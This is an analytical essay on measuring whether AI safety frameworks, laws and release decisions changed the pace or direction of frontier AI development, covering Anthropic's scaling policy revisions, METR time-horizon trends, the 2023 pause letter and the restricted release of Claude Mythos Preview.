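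People disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* in 2023 called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". A footnote in version 1.0 also ruled out the later argument about competitors by saying that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claims that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

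But Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Still, the 2023 documents describe a much firmer promise than Karnofsky does, though we can't tell from them whether the company would have kept it.

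### Delays and halted training

People credit frameworks with four kinds of effect. For Anthropic's policy, the evidence up to the 2026 revision is as follows.

| Claimed effect | Record that would show it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | A launch calendar with an earlier date, and a message that blames unfinished safeguards for the change | Nothing that ties a delay to the policy |
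| Added safeguard | Dated plans to meet the policy's standard, and messages that overrule staff who wanted less | The plans and Karnofsky's testimony, but not the messages |
| Halted training run | Computing logs that show a stop, and the order behind it | No sign of one |
| Copied policy | Drafts or emails at another company that discuss Anthropic's policy | Similar texts and suggestive dates |

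Version 3.0 describes a world in which one developer pauses for safety while the others carry on, and says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could hardly have written that if it had stopped a major training run because of its policy. It might not have counted a stop of a few days, though, so the logs would still be worth seeing.

With Claude Opus 4, the policy may even have prevented a delay. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and it noted that the tests to determine this take longer as models get closer to the threshold. The policy allowed it to apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution and launch the model while testing continued. If Anthropic had not prepared those safeguards, the policy would have required it to wait until it could rule out the need for them.

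Vague thresholds make delays hard to measure, because nobody can say when the company had to act. Pistillo reviewed the published criticism of the early frameworks and grouped it into complaints that they were too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. One of his examples is OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. Anthropic later conceded that its own thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

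Outsiders know even less about Chinese developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares official documents and company pledges. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before release, but the paper's only example of a company testing for the most serious dangers is DeepSeek, which reportedly ran such tests without publishing the results. Without published results, outsiders have almost no evidence for tracing the commitments' influence.

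### Three alternative worlds

In a world without frameworks, METR's pitch fails in 2023 and no developer publishes a policy. Anthropic would probably still have adopted much of ASL-2, since by its own account in version 1.0 those measures overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House that July. Claude Opus 4 would probably have had weaker protection against jailbreaks, if Karnofsky is right about the departments. The model might still have come out at about the same time, since nothing public shows that the policy delayed it.

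In another possible world, customers and the law produce similar practices without any frameworks. Customers might have demanded good general security, but they had little reason to want the classifiers. The law came too late to require them at the launch of Claude Opus 4. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and New York's RAISE Act from December 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. However, a company could have read drafts of the European code by January 2025.

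This world also has a problem with cotenability, because the laws drew on the frameworks. Pistillo noticed in January 2025 that a draft of the European code already contained the frameworks' core elements. In Karnofsky's experience, politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do. If we remove the frameworks in 2023, we can't assume the same laws would have replaced them on the same dates.

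In the third plausible world, safety frameworks are legally binding. Suppose that from March 31, 2025 a court could enforce version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, and the company could not amend it. Anthropic could not then have excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered that May. A strict judge might have held up the release of Claude Opus 4 until Anthropic could stop its own engineers from stealing the weights, so a long delay is more likely in this world than in the others.

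But the company would also have had a much stronger motive to conclude that the model fell below the threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that kind of conclusion about later thresholds, even though no court enforced the policy. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but it might have if a court had been enforcing the policy.

Companies that expected enforcement would also have written weaker rules. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had thought of it as hard to change. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues more generally that firms resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' freedom to respond to competitors. Imagining a binding version 2.1 is therefore useful for working out how enforcement would have affected one launch, but the plausible world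 is one in which the binding rules were weaker.

### Whether the frameworks bound anyone

Some people think the frameworks only recorded what companies would have done anyway. That is roughly true of ASL-2. The 2026 revision seems to support this view of the pause commitment too, since Anthropic dropped that commitment before it had to act on it. As one commenter on Karnofsky's post argued, a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the revision a broken promise, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety commitments.

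Karnofsky wanted the pause commitment removed because, he says, it was distorting decisions about safety every day. It made people reluctant to say that a model was dangerous, and it pushed them towards desperate attempts to reach a level of security that nobody could achieve. A rule that merely described the company's plans would have been easy to live with, so the revision counts against the idea that the commitment was empty, even though its effects were not the ones that the policy's supporters wanted. The revision also confirms that the commitment could not last once it looked burdensome.

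The opposing view is that the frameworks created expectations that later bound companies and lawmakers. The European code is good evidence for this because it shares an unusual feature with version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. The code calls for developers to define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that no current model has reached. In its policy, Anthropic promised to define each level before training models that needed the one below. Lawmakers working independently would have been less likely to arrive at this feature than at a duty to test models.

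Legislatures, however, mainly enacted the duty to have a framework. Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its commitment to pause by publishing a new document, but it could not have stopped publishing a framework without breaking California law.

Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Many of those frameworks also include a promise to stop under some conditions, as the Seoul commitments require. If one of these companies drops that promise and its staff cite Anthropic's decision in internal messages, those messages would be the first smoking-gun evidence that developers copy Anthropic's policy.

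## Measuring a change in the pace or direction of development

Few companies have opened the records that would show whether a safety framework delayed a model, so people often look for the effect in charts of AI progress. An assessor needs a measure of progress, a baseline estimating what progress would have been without the intervention, and some idea of how far below the baseline progress must fall to suggest that the intervention slowed development.

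### Training compute and the 10²⁶ threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can test the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California later used the same number in SB 53. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so in 2023 the threshold applied only to models trained with more compute than any the public had used.

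Three years later it no longer did this reliably. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had guessed much higher. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks may still be right about the largest models, because "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest ones to be above the threshold, as a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong points out.

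The threshold stopped tracking capability because developers learned to get more out of each operation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a rule with only this threshold would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, though the claim of greater efficiency also flatters the company.

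Suppose an assessor counted the Claude models above 10²⁶ training operations to find out whether SB 53 had slowed Anthropic in 2026. The count would be low, and a supporter of the law might credit the law for that, even though the models were improving quickly. The law could even have lowered the count without slowing development. If duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, a developer has a reason to stay just below that threshold and look for improvements elsewhere.

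### Loss, capability indexes and time horizons

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers and finished tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

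Loss leaves out everything the second stage adds. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could also manipulate the loss figure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

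A capability index avoids the first problem because it combines the finished model's results on many tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. But no one knows whether ten points at the bottom of such an index represent as much improvement as ten points at the top. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) contrasts this with temperature, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so a claim that progress slowed by a tenth depends partly on the choice of scale.

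METR's time horizon has units that are easier to understand. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in a few minutes.

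From 2019 to 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

The tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can mark, and models do worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. An intervention could therefore affect what AI does in practice without changing the chart,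 or the reverse.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

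### Release dates and safeguards

The gap between releases is the easiest measure to collect. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But companies decide what counts as a new model, so a company that ships small updates every month will seem faster than one that ships a large update twice a year. Release dates also miss models that a company uses only internally. A testing rule could delay a model's launch while the company's own researchers continue their work with it.

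None of these measures would register the classifiers that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4. To measure a change in direction, an assessor has to record safeguards separately. One way is to list, for each new frontier model, whether it had outside testing, filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft of the weights. Another is to count the days between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first working defence against that ability. If that number falls, the order of development has improved, even if the ability arrived on the same date.

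A list of safeguards shows only that they exist, and outsiders depend on companies for much of the detail about both safeguards and the pace of development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Extending the trend

The simplest baseline continues the old trend past the intervention, but it is difficult to choose which trend to continue. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon's doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from a horizon of five hours, these rates project horizons of 18, 34 and 87 hours a year later. If the actual horizon was 30 hours, an assessor could describe progress as well above trend, slightly below it or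 far below it, depending on the trend chosen.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has a good way to limit this freedom. It fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each one predicted held-back data. An assessor could do the same with data from before the intervention and commit to the curve that predicted best before looking at what happened next.

Comparing the trend before and after an intervention doesn't isolate its effect if something else changes the trend at the same time. Three of Epoch AI's four measures had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A safety rule that took effect as those models appeared could have slowed progress considerably, and those measures would still have accelerated.

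The old trend also includes the effects of earlier interventions. If the companies were already holding models back for testing before a new law required it, their delays are part of that trend, and comparing later development with it would measure only what the law added.

### Comparing developers

Comparing the affected company with developers that the intervention didn't affect would help separate the intervention's effect from the effects of new methods and cheaper chips, which help everyone. If reasoning models speed up the whole industry but the company with the new rule speeds up less, the rule might explain the difference.

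But there are so few frontier developers that one failed training run can change the average, and the developers influence each other. Suppose a testing rule delays the next model from Alder, the invented company, by three months. Alder's rival Birch usually learns from Alder's releases, so Birch's next model is a month late too. An assessor who treats Birch as unaffected will find a delay of only two months. If Birch instead hurries to win Alder's customers and launches a month early, the same comparison gives four months. To correct either error, the assessor needs to know about Birch's decisions.

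Rivals may also develop at different speeds for reasons unrelated to safety. In the estimates that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. This seems to imply that the rival would take longer than the leader to make the same progress, so its pace would be a poor stand-in for what the leader would have done.

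### Forecasts from before the intervention

Knowledge of the outcome can't influence a forecast written before the intervention, so using one limits hindsight bias. It also stops the assessor from choosing whichever trend gives the most convenient answer.

Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) shows how useful such a record is and how unreliable a forecast can be. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of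 tasks. That is closer to the January forecast than to the revised one, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

If a government had passed a safety law in April, supporters could have cited the March forecast to claim that the law caused a huge slowdown, while critics could have cited the January forecast to argue that it did nothing. Both forecasts would have been made honestly and recorded before the law passed. An assessor should therefore collect many forecasts and use the forecasters' past errors to decide how large an error would be surprising.

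Forecasters may also have expected the intervention. If they expected the law in January, they may have already lowered their forecasts, and the comparison would hide its effect. It is better to ask them for two forecasts, one for a world with the law and one for a world without it.

### How small a delay the charts could show

If horizons double every d months and everyone loses m months, the horizon afterwards is a fixed fraction of what the trend would have given:

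actual horizon / trend horizon = 2^(−m/d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month delay gives 2^(−1/3.6), or about 0.82. The horizon is therefore about 18% below trend.

| Delay | Shortfall if horizons double every 7 months | Shortfall if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 18% |
| 3 months | 26% | 44% |
| 6 months | 45% | 69% |

Faster progress makes a delay of a given length easier to see, but METR's measurements are too uncertain to reveal a short one. In a March 2026 review of its methods, METR (2026) said the confidence intervals for its time horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions. At the current pace, a factor of two corresponds to a delay of 3.6 months. A one-month delay would put a model about 18% below trend, and a single model could score that low by chance. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the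 horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about as much as a one-month delay would.

Uncertainty is worst for the most capable models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher. METR later added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. METR also tells readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

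A trend is more reliable than a single score, because some errors affect all the models alike. If METR overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by half and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

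Small errors in a doubling time compound. METR's interval for its 131-day doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days, so time horizons might have grown between about 5-fold and 11-fold in one year. Even without a delay, the slow end is 30% below the central estimate. An assessor trying to detect a one-month delay would be looking for a shortfall of about 15%.

Even a large change in speed is difficult to measure precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, a policy that slowed progress by a tenth would be too small to detect. Capability charts might show a halt of six months or more by every leading developer, but a company's launch calendar is much better evidence of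 a delay of a few weeks.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They didn't define "more powerful", so a laboratory could have disputed whether a particular model was covered.

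No major developer announced a pause. In May, Google said that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, and it released its first chatbot in November.

OpenAI is a less obvious case. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That could be partial compliance, but Altman didn't give the letter as the reason and criticised it for lacking technical detail. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier and may not have been ready to train its successor.

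METR's later measurements show what happened to time horizons. The last column extends a seven-month doubling time from GPT-4's score, counting in whole months.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | METR's interval | Trend from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 34 |
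| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 83 |

If every developer had made no progress for six months and then resumed at the old speed, horizons would have been at 2^(−6/7), or about 55%, of trend. The updated GPT-4 of November 2023 was at about 47%. Someone who looked only at the first two rows could conclude that the industry had paused for longer than the six months requested in the letter.

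Development had not slowed, so the chart gives a false alarm. The November model was a cheaper version of GPT-4 rather than a much larger successor, and METR's newer task set covers only 14 models, so other progress that year may be missing. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's original set, the same two versions of GPT-4 had time horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which puts the later one at 71% of trend. Fithian's result is another reason for caution, since in this range a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in time horizon.

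Progress then sped up. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By August 2025, GPT-5 was at more than three times the trend. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its own index to April 2024, about a year after the letter, and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, neither of which has an evident connection to the letter.

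The seven-month trend is also a weak baseline for this case. METR calculated it from models released between 2019 and 2025, so it includes the period that the letter might have affected. Nobody could have recorded a forecast of time horizons in March 2023, because METR introduced the measure two years later.

The research group AI Impacts collected broader forecasts before and after the letter by asking AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. The researchers did not expect a slowdown, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared between the two surveys, so it is impossible to isolate the letter's effect on their expectations.

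The figure of 55% describes a world in which the laboratories paused, and even there the gap would probably have narrowed. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers can keep improving their algorithms during a limit, then use the improvements to catch up when it ends. Computing power would also have kept growing. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that started six months late could follow its original path with half the usual share of its computers and use the rest to go faster.

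To judge what the letter did, we have to imagine that it was never published and keep everything else the same. Google would presumably still have trained Gemini, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI would have started GPT-5 sooner. The letter therefore seems to have had no direct effect on the pace of development in those six months. The evidence for this conclusion is mainly what the companies did and said, and the charts add little to it.

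### Public debate and law after the letter

The letter could have changed what voters and politicians wanted even if it didn't stop a single training run. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. But during those months ChatGPT also spread rapidly, OpenAI released GPT-4, and leading researchers and executives compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war in a second public statement in May. A poll taken in the two weeks before the letter and repeated in the two weeks after it would be better evidence than Pew's, because the release of GPT-4 would be the only other large event nearby.

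The signatories had also asked governments to track very capable AI systems and large stocks of computing power. Seven months later, Biden's order required companies to report both. The letter came first, so the claim that it influenced the order passes a hoop test. But researchers had recommended before 2023 that governments monitor computing power, and the White House was already negotiating with the companies by that summer. Drafts of the order, or officials' messages about the letter, could show whether the letter affected the order's contents or timing.

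The connection to later state laws is weaker still. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws resemble the companies' own frameworks much more than they resemble a pause. If the letter helped to produce them, it probably did so by making legislators willing to consider AI bills at all, and the best place to look for evidence of that is their correspondence from the spring of 2023.

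## A full assessment of one release decision

No major developer paused in response to the 2023 letter. Three years later Anthropic held back one model, and that decision is much better documented.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. The public could not buy it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

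### Who had access, and when

Most of the dates come from Anthropic's own documents. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that comes with a new release, staff began using an early version on February 24. The company first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many of the outside partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7. Anthropic had therefore probably chosen limited access by mid-March, so an alternative past should begin around then, well before the announcement.

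The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Amazon's cloud business, which both used and distributed the model, gave access only to customers on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

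Anthropic gave the same reason in both documents. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could use the same skill. Other developers would soon have similar models, so the company wanted defenders to start first. It planned to build stronger safeguards, try them on a less risky Opus model, and eventually offer models of this class to everyone.

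Anthropic added in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements," so the restriction is not one of that policy's achievements. The managers restricted the model without a rule requiring it, which also suggests that the policy would have let them sell it.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | Early Mythos Preview |
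| By April 7 | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| By April 30 | The public | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, subject to security checks | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public | Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model |
| June 9 | Vetted partners | Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards |
| July 16 | The public | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
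| October 6 | Security teams that qualify | Several models, in three tiers of access |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after the restriction began, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. A week earlier, on June 2, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards for such a release. Either the safeguards passed their last tests that week, or the statement was already out of date when it appeared.

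### What the assessment has to answer

Did limited access change when strong cyber capabilities became widely available, or how prepared defenders were by then, compared with what Anthropic might otherwise have done that spring?

The two halves can have different answers, because defenders might fix a lot of software during a short delay or very little during a long one. The period here runs from March to early September 2026, the date of the latest public count of repaired flaws.

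"Strong" and "widely available" also need definitions. A model might break into a badly defended network but struggle to write an exploit for a modern browser. It might be on sale to everyone but refuse most requests for help with attacks. These differences matter more than any disagreement about dates.

### Three alternatives to limited access

**General release at once** would have meant selling Mythos Preview to anyone in April, with only the safeguards it already had. This would have followed Anthropic's usual practice, since Mythos Preview was the first model for which it published a system card without releasing the model generally. But by March the managers knew what the model could do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that giving it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Hawthorn's rule lets us change the managers'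 choice but not their characters, and people who delayed their own staff's access by a day are unlikely to have ignored that danger.

It is easier to suppose that Anthropic underestimated the model. Anthropic admits in the system card that late in its evaluations it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of doing so. If nobody had caught them, or if the cyber tests had gone a little worse, the usual release might have gone ahead. This world is plausible, although it was less likely in March than what actually happened.

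**General release with stronger safeguards.** Anthropic sells the model to everyone in April, but with filters that reliably stop attackers. This world is implausible because the filters did not exist. Anthropic wrote in its *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026 that no developer had safeguards strong enough for such a model. To have them by April, its engineers would have had to start well before February, so the historian would have to assume they knew what the model could do before anyone had seen it.

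Anthropic could have used a crude filter that blocked everything to do with computer security, but in April it had no evidence that such a filter would hold up against skilled attackers, and it wanted to try new safeguards on another model first. ITPro reported that it tested them on Claude Opus 4.7. A version of this world in which Anthropic waits until the safeguards work is perfectly plausible. But the public release would then come at about the same time as the real release of Fable 5, so this version gives no evidence that limited access delayed anything.

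A world with **no announcement at all** is plausible if it begins in early March, before the partners had access. Anthropic's staff were already using the model without any public announcement, and the company only had to continue. This changes less of the actual history than either of the other two worlds. Starting it on April 7 would be implausible. By then dozens of organisations had the model, and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had received reports of flaws it had found, so somebody would have talked.

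### When rivals caught up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best dates. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test.

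| Result published in 2026 | Model | Access | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, early version | Restricted | 3 of 10 |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5 | Public | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Restricted | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5, updated figure | Public | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Public | 1 of 10 |
| By August 12 | The two best public closed models | Public | 6 and 7 of 10 |

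On the day of the GPT-5.5 result, Willison (2026) noted that anyone could already use the model, unlike Mythos Preview. A model roughly as good as Mythos Preview on this test had therefore reached the public within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on AISI's hardest short tasks, with a pass rate of 71.4% against Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

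That conclusion was partly premature. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that early comparisons used a pre-launch version of Mythos Preview, while the partners had received a much stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

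Six successes against three could easily be chance, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that big about a quarter of the time. AISI's short tasks don't separate the models either, because both solved nearly all the longest ones. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these tests measure how well a model writes exploits, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at this than GPT-5.5.

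Public models had caught up with Mythos Preview by July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that four publicly available closed models had by then completed The Last Ones, and that the best two matched or exceeded Mythos Preview's May score of 6 out of 10. However, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, and ordinary customers get versions that refuse many of the same requests.

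Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. But it was considerably weaker than the most capable models. On a test of 41 known browser flaws, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while those models did so for 20 on average.

These dates can now go into the delay formula. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, public access would have begun that day under every definition below.

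| What counts as strong capability in public hands | When it actually arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Completes The Last Ones in at least 2 of 10 attempts | By April 30 | At most 23 days |
| Matches the version of Mythos Preview that partners had | Between June 9 and August 12 | Two to four months |
| Writes exploits that well, with no effective safeguards | Not yet by July 23 | At least three and a half months |

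The range in the second row depends on whether Fable 5 counts, since it is a Mythos-level model but its safeguards block most cyber requests. The last row assumes that Mythos Preview would have gone on sale without strong cyber safeguards, as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. It also assumes that nobody found a reliable way around the safeguards on a public model before then; if someone did, the real delay was shorter.

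AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* offers a rough check on that row. In July, AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Adding that gap to April puts an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for a jump as large as this one, so the true date could be later.

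General release might also have been brief. If attacks had followed, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model, or the government could have intervened. Export controls later interrupted even the vetted organisations' access to Mythos 5, according to the list of announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A withdrawal in May would have made this alternative past more like the real one again, though attackers would have kept whatever they had found in the meantime.

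Compared with saying nothing, limited access changed the date of wide availability very little in either direction. GPT-5.5 was on sale within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it in response. The announcement might have moved OpenAI's launch by a few days, but the model would have existed anyway.

### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Many of Glasswing's partners had a longer head start than 23 days because they began in March. They had perhaps six weeks before GPT-5.5 was available to everyone, and about three months before the public could get a Mythos-level model from Anthropic, with its cyber abilities mostly blocked.

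By May 22 the partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

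Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 91% were real, although only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

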